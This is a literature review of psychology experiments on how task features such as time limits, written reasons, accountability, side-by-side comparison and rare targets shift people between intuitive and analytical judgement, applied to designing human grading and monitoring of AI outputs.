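Another engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, so it tended to give high scores to roads with low capacity. Its correlation with the right answers was −.57, the worst in the group. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, the correlation rose to .88, the best in the group. The extra minus sign had hidden that he knew more about capacity than his colleagues, or at least expressed it better.

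The engineers often made errors in their formulas, and the errors did more damage on the more analytical problems. Eight engineers made errors in their beauty formulas, but the typical faulty formula still ranked the roads almost exactly as its corrected version did (median correlation .997). The median was .72 for the seven faulty safety formulas and .67 for the nine faulty capacity formulas. Trying a formula on a few familiar roads would probably have exposed the worst errors. A developer can likewise test a scoring rubric on outputs of known quality before graders use it.

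Slips were only part of the explanation. The researchers also compared the displays on the lens model's measure of knowledge, which removes the effects of slips and inconsistency. On this measure, film strips or bar graphs beat the formula for 12 of 20 engineers on capacity, 12 of 21 on safety and 14 of 21 on beauty. These proportions are close to the two-thirds expected if engineers drew on the same amount of knowledge with all three displays. The displays may therefore have differed mainly in how well they let engineers apply what they knew.

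### Why formulas won on beauty

Eighteen of the 21 engineers judged beauty most accurately by formula, although it should have been the subject best suited to intuition. One engineer had predicted that his confidence would be "zero" and that he would be unable to say how he had reached his answer.

The engineers' formulas explain this result. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty, and 15 of them added up the factors because they could think of nothing better. Only four did this for safety, and four for capacity. A weighted sum of eight features, such as colour and vegetation, also accounted for about 94% of the variation in the public's judgements of beauty, which served as the answer key. The features overlapped so much that an engineer could choose quite poor weights and still rank the roads well.

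The engineers' formulas therefore used much the same rule as intuition, but with perfect consistency. Once the researchers removed the effect of inconsistency, the formulas' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

The formulas also relied on human perception, because their feature values were averaged ratings from 14 members of the public, who judged qualities such as how colourful or well planted each road was. The formulas only combined these ratings. Many grading rubrics divide the work in a similar way, with people judging each criterion and software adding up the scores. The beauty result gives some support to this arrangement, provided the criteria cover most of what matters.

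It also exposes a difficulty in the theory. Overlapping cues, similar weights and a linear relationship to the answer are on Hammond's list of properties that induce intuition, but a crude formula also works well under these conditions. If an overseer can name and rate the relevant cues, a simple sum should usually beat an overall impression on the problems that the theory assigns to intuition. An impression should do better mainly when it reflects something that nobody has listed.

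### Whether matching the task improved accuracy

To test correspondence, the researchers measured the gap between the task index and the cognition index in each condition and correlated it with accuracy. The average correlation was −.37, which they called weak. Engineers tended to be less accurate when their thinking was further from the task's position on the continuum. Squaring the correlation suggests that this mismatch accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in accuracy.

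The results varied by quality, which the average does not show. For capacity, 17 of 20 engineers did better as their thinking became more analytical, as the theory predicts, in at least two of three comparisons. For safety, the results matched the prediction no better than chance. For beauty, more analytical thinking again produced better judgements, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The support for correspondence therefore came from capacity, where common sense also recommends analysis. The beauty results did not support the theory's distinctive claim, that people should rely on impressions when a problem invites intuition.

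The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. The two indices measure different things in different units, and the cognition index is relative to each engineer's own range. Schaefer (2003), in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, points out that the task index can at best rank tasks by how strongly they induce analysis. The difference between scores of 6 and 4 need not equal the difference between 4 and 2, but subtracting one index from the other assumes that such differences are meaningful.

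Consistency alone could also produce much of the pattern the study found, because it is part of the cognition index and, according to the lens model, contributes directly to accuracy. When judging capacity, an engineer who became more consistent would move closer to the task's position and become more accurate, even if matching the task had no effect on accuracy. When judging beauty, the overlap works against the theory, because greater consistency would improve accuracy while moving the engineer further from the intuitive end.

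The report is inconsistent about whether accuracy improved when surface and depth were congruent. The researchers scored each condition from 0 to 2 for congruence and correlated the scores with accuracy. The printed correlation is −.18, so congruent displays went with slightly lower accuracy, but the text describes a slight benefit. The minus sign could be a misprint, but it is consistent with the report's separate analysis of each quality, where the researchers conclude that the results "clearly disconfirm" the prediction.

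The abstract of the journal version, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987), reports that accuracy was related to correspondence. It does not claim a benefit from congruence or mention that correspondence failed on beauty. A designer who wants to argue that matching the display to the problem makes people more accurate will need other evidence.

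### Other tests of inducement

A year before the engineers report, *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements* (Goldsberry, 1983) tested some of the task properties separately. In the first experiment, 24 students rated invented applicants for a secretarial job, using scores on three, four or five skills. The correlation between the students' ratings and the correct ones fell from .91 with three skills to .80 with four and .74 with five. Adding skills mainly disrupted how the students weighted them, as Hammond would expect if the students had moved towards a simpler, more intuitive strategy.

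Half the students knew the exact weight of every skill, and the rest knew only the skills' order of importance. The exact weights made no detectable difference. This result is mildly surprising because in Hammond's theory, having a rule available is one cause of analysis. Goldsberry suggests that students may have reduced the exact weights to a rough order anyway. Graders could do the same with a rubric that makes one criterion worth 20% and another 30%.

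A second experiment gave 48 students 5, 10 or 15 seconds per applicant. When all four skills counted equally, 74% of ratings fell within a narrow margin of the correct one at 15 seconds, but only 54% did at 5 seconds. When every skill had a different weight, accuracy was poor even at 15 seconds (44%) and only slightly lower at 5 (41%). Time pressure mainly made students less consistent. Both experiments fit Hammond's account, but neither could show intuition outperforming analysis, because a fixed rule determined the correct ratings.

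Goldsberry belonged to a group at Rice University, led by William Howell, that eventually varied 14 of Hammond's task properties. *Moment by Moment Variation in the Cognitive Activity of Experts* (Hamm, 1985) reports that the group's results usually, but not always, agreed with the theory. Time pressure induced intuition when people had to combine information or decide when to stop collecting it, but not in more complicated tasks, such as allocating resources in an emergency. Howell thought researchers would have to study the separate steps of such tasks.

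Hamm scored, moment by moment, what six of the highway engineers said as they thought aloud while writing their formulas. He found that they alternated between intuition and analysis, even though formula writing was the study's most analytical condition. They were more analytical, and alternated faster, when working on capacity than on beauty. Their mode of thinking also varied with the step they were working on. A single score for a long task can hide these shifts. An incident review also has many steps, so its designer may need to consider which mode each step induces.

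Later experiments asked participants to judge threats rather than roads or job applicants. Dunwoody (2000), in *Cognitive adaptation and its consequences*, varied the display and underlying structure of a threat-judgment task. Icons induced more intuitive thinking than numbers did, as the theory predicts, but changing the structure did not have the predicted effect. The paper attributes the second result to the task's complexity and to participants settling for answers that were good enough.

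Schaefer's results mostly contradicted the theory. In each of two experiments, 60 students learned to judge the threat from incoming aircraft. They practised on 120 cases, seeing the correct answer after each, and then judged 80 more without feedback. The threat rose or fell steadily with each cue for some students and followed a curve for others. In the first experiment, the curve meant that middle values signalled the greatest threat. Schaefer also varied a set of other properties, including the number of cues and how much they overlapped.

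According to the theory, nonlinear relationships induce analysis, which should make people more consistent and better able to explain their judgements. But in the first experiment, students given curved relationships were less consistent than those given straight-line ones, and in both experiments they were worse at reporting how they had weighted the cues. The straight-line group in the first experiment also showed the confidence pattern that Hammond associated with analysis. The shape of the relationship had about five times as much effect as the bundle of other properties in the first experiment, and ten times as much in the second. An index that weights every property equally can't represent this difference.

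One possible reason is that the students never properly learned the curves. Hammond's engineers had years of knowledge to apply to a nonlinear calculation, whereas Schaefer's students had 120 practice cases. A nonlinear problem may encourage analysis only in people who know, or can work out, a suitable rule. If so, a format that leads an expert overseer to reason analytically could lead a novice to guess.

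Schaefer's alternative explanation is that the experiments held constant how well the cues predicted the answer. A pilot study that varied predictability gave results consistent with the theory. Predictability may therefore explain much of the difference that other researchers have attributed to intuitive and analytical tasks in general.

An overseer's mode of reasoning depends on their condition as well as the task. Robert Mahan's *Stress-Induced Strategy Shifts Toward Intuitive Cognition* (1994) linked fatigue to more intuitive thinking, so a grader might rely more on intuition as a long shift goes on, even if the grading form stays the same.

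These experiments support a limited version of inducement. Pictures and icons tend to produce more intuitive thinking than numbers do, both among engineers and in Dunwoody's experiment. Extra cues and short time limits often have the predicted effect on simple judgements. A problem's underlying structure has a much less dependable effect, and no index can yet predict how a new combination of properties will affect a particular group of overseers.

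### Other tests of correspondence

Fewer experiments have tested whether a match between thinking and task improves accuracy. In Dunwoody's, the clearest negative result, participants were more accurate the more analytically they thought, and how well their thinking matched the task did not explain their accuracy. The paper suggests that this happened because all versions of the task were quantitative, which would favour analysis.

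That may be right, but the explanation came after the result, as it did for beauty in the engineers study, where Hammond's group wrote that they could have predicted the formulas' success if they had known the structure of the answer key in advance. A defender of correspondence can always say that a task on which analysis won must have called for analysis. The task index was supposed to prevent this by fixing each task's position beforehand, but in both studies the researchers explained the failed prediction by citing task features that the assigned position had not captured.

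Schaefer's experiments are weaker evidence against correspondence than they first appear. They tested whether students would do better on tasks with higher index scores, and the students did worse. But correspondence implies that, on a given task, people whose thinking suits it will do better than people whose thinking doesn't. It doesn't imply that analytical tasks are easier. A student could approach a difficult curve in the right way and still be less accurate than a student facing a straight line.

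Zohar Rusou, Dan Zakay and Marius Usher's *Pitting Intuitive and Analytical Thinking Against Each Other* (2013) reports a more favourable result. Its two experiments varied both how people thought and whether the task was mainly intuitive or mainly analytical. People's choices were more consistent when their mode of thinking matched the task. This design suits the question better than Schaefer's because it varies the mode of thinking separately from the task.

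However, the experiments measured consistency by transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A grader who always prefers the longer of two answers has transitive preferences but may still misjudge quality. The experiments therefore show that a suitable mode can make choices more consistent, but not that it makes them more accurate.

The correspondence hypothesis is plausible but has little direct support where it would matter most. The evidence gives designers good reason to use analysis when overseers know a valid rule and can catch slips, but it doesn't justify replacing a checklist with overall impressions just because a problem seems intuitive. A developer considering that change could have the same overseers judge comparable outputs both ways, in varied order, and compare the results with an answer key that neither method produced.

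## Experiments on single task features: time, reasons, comparison, feedback and rarity

Most tests of Hammond's theory changed several task properties at once. To learn what a longer time limit or a box for reasons does by itself, a designer needs experiments that vary only that feature. Psychologists have run many of these, but nearly always on tasks unrelated to AI, such as tasting jam, forecasting world events and searching X-rays. Few measured how people were thinking, so they are better evidence about accuracy than about mode of reasoning.

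### How a task comes to look analytical

*People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice* (Inbar, Cone and Gilovich, 2010) proposes that a task can induce a mode of thinking by sharing features with it, in addition to imposing the practical constraints that Hammond stressed. People associate reason with precision and step-by-step working, so a task with those features makes them think they should reason.

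Researchers asked 22 students whether people should make each of 25 choices, from picking a dessert to siting a toxic waste dump, by intuition or by reason. Other people rated how objectively the outcome of each choice could be judged and how much people tend to make the choice step by step. The students favoured reason more for choices that scored higher on objectivity (a correlation of .89) and on step-by-step thinking (.82).

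Two further experiments used real choices. In one, 41 students each chose a jar and could win a cookie if the experimenter drew a blue piece from it. One jar held 1 blue piece among 10 and the other held 9 among 100, so the first gave slightly better odds but had fewer winning pieces. The jar with better odds was chosen by 38% of students when the draw alone decided the prize, and by 70% when a flow chart presented the same draw as the first of three stages. In the other experiment, giving exact numbers of marbles instead of vague ones ("about 50", "a few") raised the share who chose the better of two bets from 22% to 50%.

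These are large effects for such slight changes. But the samples were small, both results barely reached statistical significance, and the person running the cookie experiment's sessions had roughly guessed the hypothesis. If the effect is real, numbering the steps on a grading form could make raters more willing to trust their reasoning over a first impression, even though the numbers add no information.

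One result conflicts with Hammond's list. People thought that complex products such as computers called for more reason than simple ones such as toothpaste, whereas Hammond expected many cues to induce intuition. Both may be right, because an overseer can believe that a long transcript deserves careful analysis but find no way to work through it and end up judging by impression. Inbar and colleagues also suggest that moderate complexity prompts people to reason but extreme complexity prevents them from doing so.

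### Time limits

In an online experiment, telling people to hurry reduced their accuracy more than telling them to reflect improved it. The 1,706 participants answered twelve statistics problems with tempting wrong answers. The researchers told one group to give the first answer that came to mind and another to reflect deeply, and let a control group work at its own pace. The hurried group got 52.2% right, 6.7 percentage points below the control group's 58.9%. The reflective group got 61.6% right, only 2.7 points above the control group, and this gain was statistically significant in just one of several analyses.

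Earlier experiments had usually compared a fast group with either a slow group or a control group, so they could not show whether slow thinking adds anything to what people do by default. This experiment included all three groups, although it used instructions rather than enforced deadlines. It also used problems on which intuition tends to be wrong, which should have favoured reflection. An instruction to reflect may have even less effect on items where first impressions are sound.

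Extra time helps little if people don't know how to use it. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered people in Nairobi about a month's pay for correct answers. Participants took much longer but did hardly any better on most tasks. The main exception was a short set of puzzles that need only simple arithmetic, where the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people already knew the arithmetic, so trying harder could help.

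Asking professionals to take more care can also slow them down without making them more accurate. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues gave 20 written cases to 204 junior doctors. They told one year's group to be quick without making mistakes and the next year's to be careful and reflective. The reflective doctors spent 89 seconds on each case and the quick ones 69, yet both groups diagnosed about 45% correctly. Doctors in both groups spent longer on the cases they got wrong, presumably because those cases were harder. A developer who treats slow grades as careful ones could therefore wrongly assume that they are more likely to be correct.

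However, McElroy, Dickinson and Levin (2020), in *Thinking about decisions*, conclude from two studies that more thought improves decisions in complex tasks but makes no difference in simple ones, so long time allowances may still be justified for difficult items. On AISI's question of whether raters need more time to reflect, the evidence suggests that a tight limit is risky, a compulsory pause is mostly wasted, and letting raters set their own pace loses little.

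### Being asked for reasons

Many grading forms have a space for the rater to explain a verdict. The best-known evidence that explaining can make judgments worse comes from *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991). In that study, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated .11 with the experts', compared with .55 for students who didn't write reasons.

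Wilson and Schooler argue that this happens because people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, people come up with ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. A rater who has to justify preferring one chatbot reply may likewise settle on its length or neat headings, because those are easier to name than whatever made the reply good.

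In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and one group rated every attribute of every course. These students also moved away from expert opinion. Going through all the attributes made the courses seem more alike, and a very long rubric may have the same effect on the options an overseer is judging.

Expert opinion is a debatable standard for judging jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home. Hogarth (2002) reports in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters about three weeks later than students who had not. Satisfaction is a reasonable test of a choice made for oneself, but it may suit oversight less well because an overseer usually judges on behalf of someone else.

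The jam result would be a problem for oversight if it applied to every kind of judgement. Mcmackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether it depends on the task. They had people estimate either how much others would like various advertisements or uncertain facts, such as the length of the Amazon. For each task, they compared asking only for answers with asking for answers and reasons. Giving reasons made people less accurate about the advertisements and more accurate about the facts.

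This is the most direct support for Hammond's correspondence hypothesis, because the researchers manipulated how people thought and measured accuracy on both kinds of task. But they used only one task of each kind, so some other difference between advertisements and rivers could explain the result. One such difference, according to Hogarth, is that a person's own reaction to an advertisement is already decent evidence of how others will react, while the first number that comes to mind for a river may come from something irrelevant. On this account, reasons help when the first answer is likely to be biased and the person can think of something relevant to correct it with.

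Later work casts doubt on whether asking people for reasons changes much. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, taught people over 250 trials to estimate how poisonous pictured bugs were from features such as leg length and number of spots. After 20 of these judgements, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

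The experiment had two versions. In the first, with 144 participants, the features interacted, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up features. In the second, with 110 participants, toxicity was a weighted sum of the features. If explaining pushes people towards rules, it should have hurt performance in the first version and helped in the second. Explaining had neither effect, and it did not change the strategies people used. Participants who gave better explanations were no more accurate than the rest.

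Hoffmann's results may differ from the jam study's because participants made each estimate before explaining it. They also saw the right answer each time during training, which would have corrected any drift. A developer who needs reasons for an audit could likewise record the verdict first, then ask for an explanation on a random sample of items. The evidence doesn't show that this makes verdicts better or worse.

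Explaining a judgement can raise or lower confidence in it. Hoffmann's participants were slightly less sure of the estimates they had just justified. But when people analyse the reasons for their behaviour, they become worse at predicting it and more confident in their predictions. A written rationale is therefore poor evidence that a rater's stated confidence is well founded.

### Accountability for process or for outcome

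People are accountable when they expect to have to justify themselves to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed how accountability affects judgement and found that it helps only under fairly special conditions. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who know the audience's views tend to adopt them, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

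*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) reports an experiment that is a fairly close parallel to incident review. In it, 248 people, some professional regulators and the rest students, judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators recalled the information more accurately and did not give extra weight to whatever they had read last.

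Professionals also feel pressure to please an audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about a draft advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information their colleagues would find acceptable over more accurate information. A red-teamer who reports to the manager responsible for a launch date could feel the same pressure.

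Employers can hold people to account for how they reached a judgement (process) or for whether it was right (outcome). *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) compared the two in three studies. Process accountability produced better judgements when the right answer was a simple sum of the cues. It had no such advantage when the cues interacted, because it encouraged people to weigh each cue separately, which doesn't work on such tasks.

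A study that compares process accountability only with outcome accountability can't show which one caused any difference. Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with none and found no benefit, and they suspect that outcome accountability makes people worse. They also cite experiments by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) in which process accountability left accuracy unchanged but improved calibration in one and discrimination in the other. Better discrimination would be useful even without a gain in accuracy.

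Over a longer period, outcome accountability did better. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast events such as a North Korean long-range missile test. They randomly assigned the forecasters to be scored on accuracy, on the quality of their forecasting process, or on both.

The study measured error by the Brier score, which squares the difference between each stated probability and what happened. In this study it could range from 0, a perfect forecast, to 2. The averaged forecasts scored 0.28 for the outcome group, 0.33 for the process group and 0.30 for the group judged on both. The differences between the groups grew over time. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members had no training and were not properly comparable with the others.

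Two features of the tournament limit what it shows about accountability. Half of the process score came from counts of activity, such as how many links a forecaster included, so people could raise their scores without thinking any better. The outcome group also received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned how events turned out but did not get its accuracy scores until the end, so some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from better feedback.

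One clear benefit of process accountability was that forecasters judged on process wrote explanations that did more to help other people improve their own forecasts. An oversight team might accept slightly worse individual judgements to get notes that colleagues can learn from. The team may have to judge graders on process anyway, because it can't hold them accountable for outcomes that nobody ever learns.

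### Judging options together or singly

Raters may rank answers differently when they see them one at a time than when they see them side by side. Christopher Hsee found such a reversal in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) when he asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new ($24, against $20 for the torn one), but people who saw both offered more for the torn one ($27, against $19).

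Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. People can judge the number of entries better when they see both dictionaries. Similarly, an overseer might easily spot a typing error in a safety plan but struggle to judge whether the plan covers enough of the relevant risks without seeing another plan.

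Later studies have replicated the effect. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a related experiment by Hsee with several thousand people in many countries. Participants who saw only one gift rated the giver of a $45 scarf, expensive for a scarf, as more generous than the giver of a $55 coat, cheap for a coat. The effect was about as large as in the original. In *Less Is Better in Separate Evaluations Versus More Is Better in Joint Evaluations* (2023), Andrew Vonasch and colleagues also confirmed that the preference reverses when people see both options.

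Joint evaluation gives more weight to differences that are hard to judge when each option is seen alone, which improves judgement only if those differences matter. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argue in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that people comparing options side by side can exaggerate small differences that they would never notice in use. This is a concern for comparative judgement of AI outputs, because the rater sees two replies while the eventual user sees only one.

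The experiments also don't show which mode of thinking people used. A side-by-side display can encourage someone to compare features point by point, which is analytical, or to pick whichever option looks better as a whole. Hsee measured prices and ratings, which could result from either process.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

A judge's overall impression tends to influence every specific rating that follows, which psychologists call the halo effect. To prevent this, *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) recommends that decision-makers choose a handful of separate dimensions in advance and score each on its own evidence, as independently as possible. They then discuss the overall verdict, for which they may use intuition.

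The idea goes back to Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted later performance poorly. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers resented being turned into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews, and that the final intuitive rating did as well as the sum.

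Research on hiring supports part of this. Paul Sackett and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), estimate that structured interviews correlate .42 with job performance and unstructured ones .19. But structured interviews usually also ask every candidate the same questions and define what counts as a good answer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from delaying the overall verdict.

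There is less support for letting people make the final decision by intuition. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled studies in which an expert and a formula combined the same information about job candidates. The formulas' predictions correlated .44 with job performance, and the experts' predictions correlated .28. Hogarth attributes the general advantage of formulas partly to their consistency. The highway engineers' formulas for beauty were also more consistent than their impressions.

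Scoring the parts helped in the army study but hurt in Wilson and Schooler's course study. One likely reason is that Kahneman picked six traits he thought relevant to soldiering, whereas the students rated every attribute they were given, important or not. An oversight task could sensibly have raters score a short list of dimensions known to matter and record their overall impression separately, with software adding up the scores. A large gap between the total and the overall impression could then prompt a second look.

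### Rare targets

Overseers who monitor a system that rarely fails may go hundreds of items without seeing a fault. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how such rarity affects performance. People looked for a tool among other objects on a cluttered background, in a task similar to baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

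Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 agent logs, 100 of which contain a fault, and misses faults at the same rates. The reviewer would miss about 30 of the 100, but a developer who had tested the reviewer on a set in which half the logs were faulty would expect about 7. Testing on a balanced set could therefore lead developers to badly overestimate how well reviewers will do at work.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that some of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they let people take back their last response, and the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then used harder displays resembling real baggage and found that people still often missed some types of rare targets, even when they could correct their responses (*Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of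 Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, 2009). An undo button is easy to add and worth having, but it won't solve the problem on difficult material.

Rarity also affects experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a single set, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%.

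When targets are rare, people mostly become more reluctant to say "yes", and they also give up searching sooner. They don't lose much of their ability to tell a target from a harmless object. When targets are common, people catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Planting extra faults in a reviewer's queue should therefore increase both catches and false alarms, so the developer has to decide whether misses or false alarms are worse.

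Rarity can also have the opposite effect. David Levari and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), asked people to say whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple ones blue. Similarly, as clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. As a model improves, a grader looking for harmful replies could also begin to flag more ambiguous ones, and the developer would then see a steady rate of harm even though harmful replies had become rarer.

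When targets are rare, feedback seems to determine whether people become stricter or looser about what counts as one. Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues, in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), found that people who learned after each item whether they were right became stricter. For the coloured dots, people without feedback became looser. Graders of AI outputs seldom get feedback on each item, so concept drift may be the greater danger for borderline content, and missed targets the greater danger when a fault is hidden in a long record. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used AI outputs.

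Feedback can also be part of the remedy for errors on rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. Afterwards, people kept a better standard for deciding whether a target was present through long periods with few targets and no feedback. A monitoring team could practise the same way on logs containing known faults, at the start of a shift and at intervals during it.

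### Hard-to-read type and unconscious thought

Two simple ways of changing how people think became famous and then failed larger tests. One was to print a problem in hard-to-read type. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, faint type. The researchers proposed that the effort of reading made people distrust their first answer.

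*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Andrew Meyer and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering several thousand people. It found that hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but had no effect on their answers, which fits the weak results for instructions to slow down.

The other idea was that people make complex choices better if they stop thinking about them. In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues described four imaginary cars by twelve attributes each. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. The anagram solvers were more likely to choose the best car, supposedly because their unconscious minds had combined all the attributes.

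Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested this with 399 participants, many more than the original study had, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the published studies and found that the positive results came mainly from small samples. John Payne and colleagues (2008) had already shown that the comparison was flawed because the deliberating group had to keep thinking for longer than people normally would. When participants could decide at their own pace, they did as well as the distracted ones.

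These failures are evidence against particular tricks, but mostly not against the wider theory. They are also a reason to be cautious about the cookie experiment and the jam study, whose samples were about the same size as Alter's.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Whether an overseer should rely on a first impression depends partly on where it came from. James Shanteau, in *Competence in Experts* (1992), compared professions where studies had found experts reliable with professions where studies had not. The reliable group included weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots. The unreliable group included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, parole officers and intelligence analysts. The reliable experts tended to judge things rather than human behaviour, and to face similar problems repeatedly, under fairly stable conditions and with feedback on their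 decisions.

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein reached a similar view from opposite starting points. Kahneman had spent his career documenting intuitive errors, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that skilled intuition requires long practice with prompt, clear feedback in an environment regular enough to learn from. They also agree that an expert's confidence does not indicate whether these conditions hold.

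Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if people receive accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or distorted. In a wicked environment, experience can make people more confident in a mistaken belief. An overseer who blocks a model's output never learns whether it would have done any harm, just as a lender who turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

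By these standards, oversight tasks vary. A red-teamer sees within seconds whether a message got past a safeguard, so experienced red-teamers may well develop good instincts about what to try next. A grader whose verdicts go straight into training gets no feedback on them. An incident reviewer sees few cases, each different from the last. The OpenAI testers who felt that the GPT-4o update was off had talked with many models, but it is unclear how often they had found out whether such feelings were right.

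Overseers also work in a less regular environment than weather forecasters do. The atmosphere behaves much as it did ten years ago, but developers replace their models every few months, so a cue that once signalled a made-up citation may mean nothing in the next version. Developers could slow this loss of skill by regularly giving overseers checked cases from the current model and showing the right answer soon after each judgement.

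Unlike Hammond, Hogarth suggests choosing between the modes by comparing how biased a person's first answer is likely to be with how hard the problem is to analyse. Analysis should work better when the bias is large and the calculation is easy, as when someone checks an optical illusion with a ruler, and intuition should work better when the bias is small and the calculation is hard. He makes no prediction for cases where the bias is large and the calculation is hard, and much of the oversight of advanced AI may fall into this category. Hogarth notes that the framework as a whole is untested.

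The last column of the table rates the evidence for each feature on the kinds of task that psychologists have studied, not how well the results would carry over to AI oversight.

| Feature | Effect on mode | Effect on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to answer fast | Towards intuition | Lower on problems with a known rule | Strong |
| Instruction to reflect for longer | Towards analysis, at least in time spent | Little or no gain over a person's own pace | Moderate |
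| Precise or step-by-step presentation | Towards analysis | Better choices in two experiments | Weak: small samples |
| Reasons given before the judgement | Probably towards analysis | Lower on matters of taste, higher on factual estimates | Weak to moderate: few studies |
| Reasons given after the judgement | No detectable change | No detectable change | Moderate: two experiments in one paper |
| Accountability for process | Sometimes towards weighing cues separately | Mixed; may improve calibration or discrimination | Moderate, with conflicting results |
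| Accountability for outcome | Unclear | Better than process accountability in long-run forecasting | Moderate: one large study, with unequal feedback |
| Options judged together | Unclear | Depends on whether hard-to-judge qualities matter | Strong for changed preferences, weak for accuracy |
| Parts scored before the whole | Towards analysis | Higher if the parts are well chosen | Strong for structured interviews, weak for the delay itself |
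| Rare targets | Unclear; people stop searching sooner | More misses, or a looser standard if feedback is absent | Strong for misses in visual search, moderate for looser standards |
| Prompt, accurate feedback | Makes intuition more reliable over time | Higher where the task is regular | Moderate: mostly comparisons between professions |
| Hard-to-read type | No reliable effect | None | Strong evidence against a benefit |
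| Distraction before a complex choice | No reliable effect | None | Strong evidence against a benefit |

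## Experiments on formats for grading AI outputs

Most of the experiments so far used materials such as jam, roads and X-rays, but researchers have also compared formats for grading AI outputs, mainly legal documents, chatbot replies and translations. These studies measured accuracy, agreement and time but rarely looked at how the graders were thinking. A format may therefore do well for reasons unrelated to whether graders used intuition or analysis, such as a better list of criteria or a display that makes differences easier to see.

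### Where common formats fall on the continuum

Graders of AI outputs often use rubrics or pairwise choices, the simplest form of comparative judgement. They also commonly give a single reply a thumbs up or down (a quick vote), rate it on a scale such as 0 to 100 (a single score), or highlight every fault and say how serious it is (error marking). A formula usually turns the error marks into a score.

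Hammond's list of task properties suggests roughly where each format belongs.

| Format | Properties that induce intuition | Properties that induce analysis | Probable position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick vote | Whole reply at once, no rule, little time | Only two possible answers | Near the intuitive end |
| Pairwise choice | Two whole replies at once, no rule | Only two possible answers, and time to check differences one by one | Intuitive half |
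| Single score | Whole reply at once, no rule for combining its qualities | Written descriptions of what each score means, if the form has them | Intuitive half |
| Rubric | Each criterion still judged by eye | Task divided into parts, with a rule for adding them up | Analytical half |
| Error marking | Errors recognised by feel | Each error located and classified, with a formula for the total | Analytical half |

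These positions are inferences from the theory, and a time limit or other details of a task could shift them.

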